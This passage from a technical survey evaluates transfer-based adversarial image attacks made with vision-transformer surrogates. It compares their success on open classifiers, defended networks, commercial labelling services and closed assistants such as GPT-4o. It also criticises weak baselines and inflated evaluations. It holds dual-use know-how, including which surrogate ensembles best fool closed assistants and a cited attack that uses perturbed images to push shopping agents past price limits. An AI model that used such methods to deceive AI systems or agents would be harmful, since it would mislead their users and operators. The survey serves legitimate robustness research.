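| Variance tuning | 65.0 | 59.8 | 51.7 | 60.4 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 77.0 |

With the momentum attack, the transformer is the better surrogate for both kinds of target, as Liu and colleagues claim. With variance tuning, ResNet-50 overtakes it on convolutional networks, and with PGN it leads there by 12 points, while ViT-B/16 keeps only a small lead on transformers. So the claim holds for weak attacks and becomes a preference for one's own family as the attacks improve. (The two studies may differ in their images and weights, but a gap of 12 points is larger than the differences between them on LL2S.)

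The second half of the claim looks dated. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the momentum attack fools the benchmark's ViT on only 14.5% of images, but OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations of the input, fools it on 90.6%. OPS also averages 98.7% on the three other convolutional networks and 96.2% on PiT, Visformer and Swin. LL2S, the strongest of the transformer attacks, averages 86.8% and 85.8% on those two groups with the ViT as the surrogate.

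Against those three convolutional networks, LL2S from the ViT and PGN from a ResNet-50 have the same average, 86.8%. An attacker who expects a convolutional target therefore has little reason to choose a transformer as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons across types of attack, because an attacker can combine the types. This is fair, and FPR did gain from random transformations of the image. The more useful measure is then how much a transformer method adds to a strong general attack, but the papers mostly report how much it adds to momentum.

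### Defended targets

Zhang and colleagues tested three convolutional networks that had been trained on adversarial examples as well as clean images. Against these, adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 have average success rates of 19.5% with the momentum attack, 26.3% with PNA, 29.0% with variance tuning and 29.3% with TGR. TGR's lead over variance tuning is 0.3 points here and 6.0 points for examples made on PiT-B, where it was largest. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between defended and undefended convolutional networks as small, but for TGR it is 13 points with examples from ViT-B/16 and 29 points with examples from PiT-B.

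The benchmark covers a wider range of defences, five in all:

- An adversarially trained network.
- HGD, a denoiser that a network applies to the image before classifying it.
- Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer.
- NRP, a separate network that purifies the image.
- DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes the noise together with the perturbation, using a diffusion model (a generative model trained to turn noise into images).

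| Attack | Surrogate | Adversarially trained (%) | HGD (%) | Smoothing (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | ResNet-50 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| PNA with PatchOut | ViT | 42.9 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 25.4 |
| TGR | ViT | 45.4 | 47.1 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | Own model | 45.9 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 62.0 | 26.1 |
| ATT | ViT | 45.2 | 49.7 | 36.1 | 60.7 | 33.4 |
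| FPR | ViT | 46.4 | 47.0 | 35.4 | 63.0 | 30.9 |
| LL2S | ViT | 44.5 | 70.7 | 40.8 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
| PGN | ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Every transformer attack scores between 42.9% and 46.4% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.7% for the plain iterative attack. The network's errors on clean images probably account for most of these scores, so the true gains are at most a few points. LL2S, which is far ahead on undefended networks, ranks fifth of the six transformer attacks on this one.

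Purification is a weaker defence against LL2S than against the others. LL2S fools the target behind DiffPure on 57.4% of images, compared with 34.0% for TGR. This may be because LL2S alters its surrogate in many ways at once, so the perturbation has to work on a network whose computation is already disturbed. Even so, PGN from a ResNet-50 beats LL2S on all five defences except DiffPure, and OPS beats it on all five by wide margins. The high-scoring attacks tend to average gradients over many versions of an image. A perturbation that survives random transformations should also survive some purification, whatever the surrogate's architecture.

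### Momentum integrated gradients

In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, set out to fool both kinds of target from one surrogate without touching its internals. Their attack, MIG, replaces the gradient in the momentum attack with the integrated gradient, a measure from interpretability research of how much each pixel contributes to the model's answer. It starts from an image $b$ without content, usually all black, and adds up the gradients at $s = 20$ points on the straight line from $b$ to the current image $x$:

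$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\left(b + \frac{k}{s}(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model gives to a class. Ma and colleagues argue that integrated gradients transfer because of implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients, even if their internals differ. Ordinary gradients also have this property, since a function's gradient doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. So it can't explain why integrated gradients transfer better than ordinary ones.

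A simpler explanation follows from the formula. When $b$ is black, the 20 points are darker copies of the image. The factor $x_i - b_i$ is then the pixel's value, which is never negative, so it can't change the sign of the gradient. It stays nearly constant over the attack, so it hardly affects how the momentum builds up. MIG is therefore close to a momentum attack that averages the gradient over 20 darkened copies of the image. SIM, an older general attack, does much the same with several scaled copies.

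With ResNet-50 as the source model, MIG and SIM both average 47.9% over the benchmark's 13 targets, and they differ by at most 1.2 points on any one target. Variance tuning averages 52.7% and the momentum attack 38.3%.

MIG does far better in Ma and colleagues' experiments than this modest ranking suggests. They attacked 5,000 images in 25 steps, using three DeiT models as surrogates. The next table gives average success rates on three convolutional targets (DenseNet-201, a ResNet-50 variant called BiT and the more recent ConvNeXt) and on five transformers.

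| Surrogate | Momentum, convolutional (%) | Self-ensemble with refinement, convolutional (%) | MIG, convolutional (%) | Momentum, transformers (%) | Self-ensemble with refinement, transformers (%) | MIG, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 49.1 | 56.7 | 69.9 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| DeiT-S | 52.5 | 65.7 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| DeiT-B | 51.1 | 70.3 | 81.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 89.9 |

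MIG beats self-ensemble with refinement by 11 to 13 points on convolutional networks and needs no extra training. Its gain is also larger against convolutional networks than against transformers, whereas PNA and TGR usually gain more against transformers. But MIG computes 20 gradients in each of 25 steps, or 500 per image, while the momentum attack with the same number of steps computes 25. Variance tuning similarly computes gradients at other images, but Ma and colleagues cite it without running it. In the benchmark, variance tuning does better than MIG from a ResNet-50. These sources include no comparison of the two on a transformer surrogate, so MIG may not beat general attacks that use as much computation, even though it beats the transformer-specific attack.

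The ablation shows that integrated gradients and momentum correct different weaknesses. With DeiT-B as the surrogate and the larger ViT-L as the target, the plain iterative attack succeeds on 45.9% of 1,000 images. Momentum alone raises this to 60.2%, and integrated gradients alone raise it to 65.9%. Using both raises it to 87.9%, a larger gain than their separate gains combined.

### Adding a convolutional surrogate

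If adversarial examples transfer better to models of the same type as the surrogate, an attacker who doesn't know the target's type can use a transformer and a convolutional network together as surrogates. Ma and colleagues tested this with MIG by averaging the integrated gradients of two surrogates at every step. The table gives average success rates on the three convolutional targets and on four transformers.

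| Surrogates | Convolutional (%) | Transformers (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 85.1 | 51.3 | 65.8 |
| DeiT-S | 77.7 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| VGG-19 and MNASNet | 91.6 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| DeiT-T and DeiT-S | 84.0 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| VGG-19 and DeiT-S | 90.0 | 92.5 | 91.4 |

Adding VGG-19 to DeiT-S raises success on convolutional networks by 12 points and lowers it on transformers by less than one point. Adding a second transformer, the small DeiT-T, raises success on convolutional networks by only 6 points. The mixed pair has the best overall average, but it leads the pair of transformers by less than a point, so its main benefit is more even success across the two kinds of network. How the surrogates are combined also matters. Making one perturbation on each model separately and averaging the two gave 81.7%, worse than DeiT-S alone, probably because neither perturbation is adjusted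 to the other model's mistakes.

Adversarial examples made only on ensembles of convolutional networks transfer less well to plain transformers than to hybrids or Swin. In the benchmark, examples from the basic ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 fool Swin and the hybrids PiT and Visformer 61.8% of the time on average, but the ViT only 32.2% of the time. The hybrids and Swin, which attends within small windows, apparently share more with convolutional networks than a ViT does.

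Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, went further with an attack called NAMEA, which uses two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) and two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3). "Attention" here means the regions that a heat map, computed from gradients and features, marks as important for the answer. Unlike a transformer's internal attention map, such a heat map can be computed for any network. Zou and colleagues suppose that the regions important to transformers are unimportant to convolutional networks, and vice versa, so a perturbation should also cover the regions that are unimportant to a given surrogate.

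At each of ten steps, NAMEA does the following:

1. It takes 16 small steps with the ordinary gradient, each on one surrogate drawn at random.
2. It starts again from the same image and takes another 16 steps, but before each one it covers the surrogate's important region with random noise, so that the gradient comes from the rest of the image.
3. It adds the final gradients from the two runs, using the second only outside the important region, and updates the image once.

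The evidence for the premise is thin. When Zou and colleagues masked the image region important to ResNet-18 with noise, other convolutional networks lost up to 30 points of accuracy and transformers lost less than 10. This could mean that transformers rely on other regions, or that they are less affected by missing patches, which would fit the redundancy that Liu and colleagues found in them.

The method works regardless of the reason. Zou and colleagues used a budget of 8, half the usual size, so their success rates are lower than those elsewhere. The table shows average rates on nine transformer-type targets and eight convolutional networks. The main competitor is SMER, an ensemble attack that also visits the surrogates in random order.

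| Attack on the four surrogates | Transformers (%) | Convolutional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble with momentum | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| SMER with momentum | 48.4 | 54.3 |
| NAMEA with momentum | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| Plain ensemble with momentum and input diversity | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| SMER with momentum and input diversity | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| NAMEA with momentum and input diversity | 77.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA gains about as much on convolutional networks as on transformers, which is the purpose of a mixed ensemble. However, the plain ensemble with input diversity reaches 63.5% on convolutional networks, the same as NAMEA without input diversity. The random resizing adds almost no computation, whereas NAMEA computes 32 gradients per step plus the heat maps, compared with four gradients for the plain ensemble. In the same comparison on transformers, NAMEA leads by nearly 9 points. When NAMEA and SMER both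 use input diversity, NAMEA leads by about 5 points on each kind of target.

Leaving out the steps on the ignored regions lowers NAMEA's average by 9.2 points, but it also halves the number of gradients. To test whether the smaller number of gradients explained the drop, Zou and colleagues replaced the masking with random shuffling and rotation of image blocks, keeping the number of copies equal. NAMEA with masking still did best, so the ignored regions seem to add something beyond more samples. Leaving out the final component, which scales the gradients with the same formula as GNS for transformers, lowers the average by only 2 points.

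Transformer surrogates can also be effective against convolutional targets. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* used four, two of them hybrids, and reached 88.3% on its convolutional targets, though with twice the budget of Zou and colleagues and on different networks.

### Choices that inflate a gain

Several habits of evaluation make the attacks look better against convolutional networks than they are, or make the gains hard to compare:

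- Many of the targets are old. Zhang and colleagues used Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-v2-152, which all date from around 2016. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, is much harder to fool. MIG from DeiT-T succeeds on 82.3% of images against DenseNet-201 and on 51.4% against ConvNeXt. The weights matter as well as the architecture. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer pretrained ResNets, whose training included stronger image augmentation and made them more robust.
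- The baseline is often too weak. Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks published after variance tuning fail to beat it. AI-FGTM averages 36.3% over their 13 targets and AdaMSI-FGM 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for variance tuning. Most papers on transformer attacks report the gain over momentum first.
- Developers tuned settings on the target models, as with the drop ratios in LL2S and the five blocks in FPR.
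- Computation differs by a factor of up to 50 between attacks that share a table. Wang and colleagues ask authors to report the cost, and few of these papers list the number of gradients beside the success rate.
- The label "defended" can cover ordinary networks. Zou and colleagues list Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 among their six defence models, although Zhang and colleagues use the same two architectures as normally trained targets. Without them, NAMEA's average falls from 74.2% to 71.3%.
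- Some studies test adversarial examples as floating-point numbers and never save them as image files. After ten steps of 1.6, a colour value that moved up eight times and down twice has changed by 9.6, and a file can only store 10. Rounding of this size may do little harm to a strong attack, but compression to JPEG changes more, and a real attacker has to send a file.

Unlike the rest, counting clean errors doesn't exaggerate the gain of one attack over another, because no attack can improve on an image that the target already gets wrong.

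## Whether the gains hold against commercial models

All the targets discussed so far have been image classifiers that researchers downloaded and ran themselves. An attacker targeting a commercial model also can't tell how the vendor processes an image before it reaches a network. Of five recent attacks built for transformers (LL2S, FPR, ATT, TESSER and the four-surrogate ensemble attack), only two have published results on anything other than open classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested FPR on two commercial image-labelling services, and Liu and colleagues tested LL2S on four open-weight chat models that accept images. Neither group tested a closed chat assistant.

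### Three kinds of target

An open-weight vision-language model combines an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. Anyone can download the weights, so an attack on such a model is not evidence about a commercial system. The encoder is usually a vision transformer and may closely resemble the surrogate. LLaVA-v1.5, for example, uses a CLIP encoder, and CLIP models are also the usual surrogates in attacks on chat models. If surrogate and target share an encoder, the attacker already has the weights of the part of the target that processes the image.

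A commercial labelling service takes an image and returns labels with confidence scores. The vendor doesn't disclose the network, and the labels come from its own vocabulary rather than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A closed multimodal assistant such as GPT-4o answers questions about an image in free text. Its encoder is also undisclosed, and filters may check the image or the answer.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies perturbed images that get shopping agents to exceed a price limit. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP-ViT-L/14 as the target encoder, 52% with EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT-6B. The paper describes these figures as rounded and only indicative, but the drops of 30 to 43 points are larger than most of the gains reported for one transformer attack over another. A high success rate on an open model with a CLIP encoder is therefore weak evidence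 that an attack will work on an assistant whose encoder is unknown.

### What counts as success

The three kinds of target return different things, so a success rate measures something different for each.

| Target | What it returns | What the tester counts | What can look like a success without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model choosing from a list | One label | A wrong label | The model also mislabels the clean image |
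| Labelling service | Several labels with scores | A changed or missing label | A synonym or a broader term replaces the label |
| Closed assistant | Free text | An answer that a judge calls wrong | Ordinary variation between answers, or a mistake by the judge |

A labelling service might return "golden retriever", "dog" and "grass" for a clean photo and "dog", "grass" and "pet" for the perturbed one. The top label has changed, but every label still fits the photo. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on how the tester matched the service's labels to the correct class.

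A changed caption is even weaker evidence, because an assistant may describe the same clean photo as "a dog on a lawn" one time and "a puppy sitting in a garden" the next. The tester therefore needs a person or another language model to judge whether the answer gets the main object wrong or, in a targeted attack, whether it matches the content the attacker chose. If the judge gives a similarity score, the success rate depends heavily on the cut-off. If five images score 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a cut-off of 0.3 gives a success rate of 80% and a cut-off of 0.6 gives 40%.

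### Why the clean-image error rate matters

Let $c$ be the share of clean images that the target gets wrong, and $a$ the share of perturbed images that it gets wrong. If the perturbation never corrects a mistake, the success rate among images that the target first got right is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c} .$$

If a target fails on 40% of clean images and 70% of perturbed ones, the attack removed half of its correct answers, not 70%. Clean errors also make attacks look more alike, because they multiply the difference between two attacks' success rates by $1-c$, where $c$ is the clean error rate.

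*ViT-EnsembleAttack* reports success rates between 97.4% and 98.0% against a version of ViT-B/16 trained to resist adversarial examples, under all 20 combinations of ensemble method and base attack. The weakest combination, a plain ensemble without momentum, fooled the seven other transformers on only 48% to 64% of images. The hardened model failed about equally often under weak and strong attacks, so it was probably misclassifying the clean images too, perhaps because of a preprocessing error. However, the paper states that all its target models classify almost all of the chosen images correctly, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

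Anyone can repeat the clean test on an open classifier, but a vendor may later change a commercial model, so the tester has to run the clean and perturbed images on it at about the same time.

### What the five attacks were tested on

| Attack | Target other than an open classifier | Paper published | Images | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL2S | LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and DeepSeek-VL (all open-weight) | 2025 | 1,000 | PGN and other attacks | 2.2 points ahead of PGN on average |
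| FPR | Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (labelling services) | 2025 | 50 | TGR and GNS | 86% and 80% success |
| ATT | None named | 2024 | – | – | – |
| TESSER | None | 2025 | – | – | – |
| Four-surrogate ensemble attack | None | 2025 | – | – | – |

None of the five papers reports a result on a closed assistant, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers only open classifiers and defences. Ming and colleagues list vision transformers, undefended convolutional networks and defended convolutional networks as the targets of ATT. Guesmi and Shafique call robustness to strong defences "an essential property for real-world attack scenarios", but the defended targets in their experiments are three adversarially trained Inception-type networks.

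### LL2S on open vision-language models

Liu and colleagues made their adversarial examples on ViT-B/16, gave them to the four chat models with a list of 1,000 label names, and asked each model to pick the best label. An attack succeeded if the model picked a wrong label, so the test did not measure whether the examples cause misleading descriptions or harmful answers.

LL2S beat PGN, the general attack that came second, by an average of 2.2 points. Its lead over the second-best method was 5.5 points on Qwen and 2.6 on InternVL, which Liu and colleagues call the two most robust of the four models. An average lead of 2.2 points over four models adds up to 8.8, and Qwen and InternVL account for 8.1 of that, so LL2S and PGN were almost level on LLaVA and DeepSeek. Against open classifiers, with adversarial examples also generated from ViT-B/16, the average lead was about 10 points.

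The lead may be smaller because both attacks had already fooled the easier models on nearly every image they could. The advantage of LL2S may also depend on the target being trained to classify ImageNet, as the surrogate was. Or clean errors may hide part of the lead, since picking one name out of 1,000 is hard for a small chat model. However, clean errors would have to affect about 78% of images to shrink a 10-point lead to 2.2. Liu and colleagues give the success rates only in a chart, and their text gives no clean error rate, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

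The test shows that adversarial examples made on an ordinary ImageNet classifier can transfer to chat models, but that the choice between LL2S and a strong general attack matters much less there.

### FPR on two labelling services

Ren and colleagues ran the only test in this group on a commercial product. They selected 50 images that the service had classified correctly, so the clean error rate is zero. They made the adversarial examples on ViT-B and compared three attacks, all built on momentum. The last column of the table gives the average over the 12 open classifiers in their main experiment, excluding the surrogate.

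| Attack | Baidu Cloud | Aliyun | 12 open classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 39 of 50 (78%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 76.9 |
| GNS | 38 of 50 (76%) | 37 of 50 (74%) | 77.3 |
| FPR | 43 of 50 (86%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 84.3 |

The commercial services were about as easy to fool as the open classifiers. The services do not seem to have had a defence that stopped these perturbations, and their unknown architecture and training data gave them little protection.

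The ranking of the attacks is much less certain. FPR fooled Baidu Cloud on four more images than TGR did, and Aliyun on one more. At best for FPR, it fooled Baidu Cloud on every image that TGR did, plus four others. Even then, two equally good attacks that differed on four images would split them 4–0, in favour of one or the other, about one time in eight. Fifty images are too few to establish the "clear advantage" that Ren and colleagues report for FPR.

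The comparison also omits the plain momentum attack, which averaged 50.9% on the open classifiers, and any strong general attack such as PGN, so it is unclear how much any of the three transformer methods gained against a commercial service. If momentum had reached about 50% there, the gain would be roughly 25 to 35 points, but momentum may have done better, which would make the gain smaller. Ren and colleagues do not explain how they matched the services' labels to ImageNet classes or say when they ran the test.

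The experiments also tested the attacks after JPEG compression, which a real service might apply. On 13 open models including the surrogate, compression lowered FPR's success rate from 85.4% to 84.5% and TGR's from 78.6% to 77.7%. The momentum attack's rate rose from 54.4% to 57.5%, probably because compression also causes some errors on clean images. Ordinary JPEG compression is therefore unlikely to stop these attacks, although a service may also resize or crop the image.

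### Earlier studies of services on sale

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao et al., 2022) reports a large study of transfer attacks on the image services of major cloud platforms. Several of its findings differed from earlier laboratory results. Simpler surrogates did not reliably transfer better, and no surrogate architecture was best throughout. The study did not include attacks on attention or token gradients, so it doesn't settle whether those help. But it suggests that rankings of surrogates or attacks on open classifiers may not hold for commercial services, and applying the published results for ATT and TESSER to those services would mean assuming that they do.

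Dong and colleagues (2023) judged attacks by the assistants' image descriptions instead of predicted labels in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They made adversarial examples on open image encoders and vision-language models, and counted a success only if the assistant got the main object wrong, ignoring errors in colour, number or background. The attack succeeded on 22% of images with Bard, 26% with Bing Chat and 86% with the Chinese assistant ERNIE Bot. These rates differ so much that a result on one assistant is a poor guide to another. Dong and colleagues also found that Bard had separate detectors for faces and toxic images, which a test on the image encoder alone would not reveal.

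### Closed assistants in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks on assistants mostly use image-text encoders such as CLIP as surrogates. Because CLIP learns from captions, its features cover a much wider range of content than 1,000 class labels. An attacker can therefore try to make a picture's features resemble those of other content, instead of raising the loss on the correct class. This method, called feature matching, suits targeted attacks. Their success rates are not comparable with the untargeted rates in most of the transformer literature.

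The highest claimed success rate comes from a 2025 paper cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), a targeted attack on vision-language models. The 2025 paper's title begins *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its method combines random crops of the image with feature matching on several CLIP encoders. The crops vary the input, much as input diversity does in attacks on classifiers, but the method doesn't reduce or reweight the gradients of attention maps or tokens.

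*ADVEDM* (2025) attacks models that guide robots and other embodied agents, aiming to change what the model perceives about particular objects while leaving the rest of the scene intact. Its black-box test used 100 photographs from MS-COCO, a budget of 16 and four surrogates (three CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder). The paper refers to four commercial targets but names only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success rates for the two versions of the attack were about 20% and 30% lower than in a grey-box setting, where the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. The paper still describes the remaining effect as notable.

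*ADVEDM* uses SSA-CWA to make its examples transfer. This method varies the image's frequencies and adjusts the update to several surrogates, and neither technique requires the surrogates to be transformers. The sample is also small. If an attack succeeds on half of 100 images, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way, so only large differences between assistants are meaningful.

The best evidence on which choice matters comes from *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, where the developers varied the surrogates and measured success against GPT-4o:

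| Surrogates | Success against GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16 |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41 |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43 |
| The same three and InternVL | 45 |

Examples optimised on two surrogates together fooled GPT-4o on 41% of images, compared with 13% and 16% for examples made on each surrogate alone. If all the tests used the same images, the joint attack succeeded on at least 12% of them where both single-surrogate attacks had failed. The third and fourth surrogates added only two points each. The developers conclude that most of the transfer comes from attacking what CLIP-based models have in common, with diminishing returns after two strong surrogates.

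These figures are also rounded, and the developers call the comparison descriptive. The figures aren't enough to identify GPT-4o's encoder. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o was close to the 39% and 45% it reached on the two encoders outside the CLIP family. This is consistent with GPT-4o using an encoder unlike CLIP, but other differences between the models could produce the same rate.

The gap between 45% and over 90% against the same assistant shows how much the task matters. Getting an agent to violate a price limit is a different goal from getting an assistant to describe the wrong picture. Comparisons of methods have to keep the task and the judge fixed.

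### Whether token-gradient methods contribute

Methods such as PNA and TGR could in principle work with these surrogates. Many CLIP encoders are vision transformers with the same kinds of tokens and attention maps, and both methods change only the backward pass, so they can be used with a feature-matching loss as easily as with a classification loss. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which improves transfer from image encoders to large vision-language models, cites the papers that introduced PNA and TGR.

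None of the results above isolates the effect of a token-gradient rule on a closed assistant. The reported successes come from attacks that also used CLIP-type surrogates, combined several surrogates, varied the image or matched features. A fair comparison would keep these choices fixed and add only the attention or token-gradient rule. It would start with open-weight models, where researchers can measure the clean error rate and repeat the test.

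The closest evidence comes from *One Attack to Fool Them All*, where success against chat models depended on how much dropout the CLIP surrogates used. This gives some support to the view that an attack overfits a fixed network. It doesn't support the views about attention gradients or extreme token gradients, because dropout randomly changes the surrogate's computation, not selected gradients.

Token-gradient methods may gain less against commercial models than against open classifiers. An attack that already averages over several encoders and many crops has less overfitting left to remove, and one that succeeds on over 90% of images has little room to improve. The small lead of LL2S over PGN on chat models is consistent with this, though that test used a single classifier as the surrogate. A harder assistant or a stricter judge would leave more room for a gain.

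### Which of the tested models are still current

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced every assistant of theirs in these tests with later generations. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 were no longer their vendors' leading models by October 2026. Even *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, which appeared in April 2026, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of the tests discussed here covers an assistant that was its vendor's leading model in late 2026. (Vendors sometimes keep selling older models to developers, so a replaced model is not always a withdrawn one.)

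The old results may not apply to newer assistants, which may be harder to fool because they have better encoders or examine an image more than once before answering. Newer assistants may also share features with the open encoders that attackers use and be just as easy to fool. The early results on Bard, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot differed by up to 64 points within a single study, so it is hard to guess without a test whether newer assistants are easier or harder to fool.

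It is less clear whether the gains still hold on Baidu Cloud and Aliyun, because a vendor can replace the network behind a labelling service without changing the service's name. Without a test date or version number, nobody can check whether the services that FPR fooled in 2025 still run the same models. Anyone can rerun the LL2S comparison on the four open-weight models, whose weights don't change, and add the missing clean error rate.
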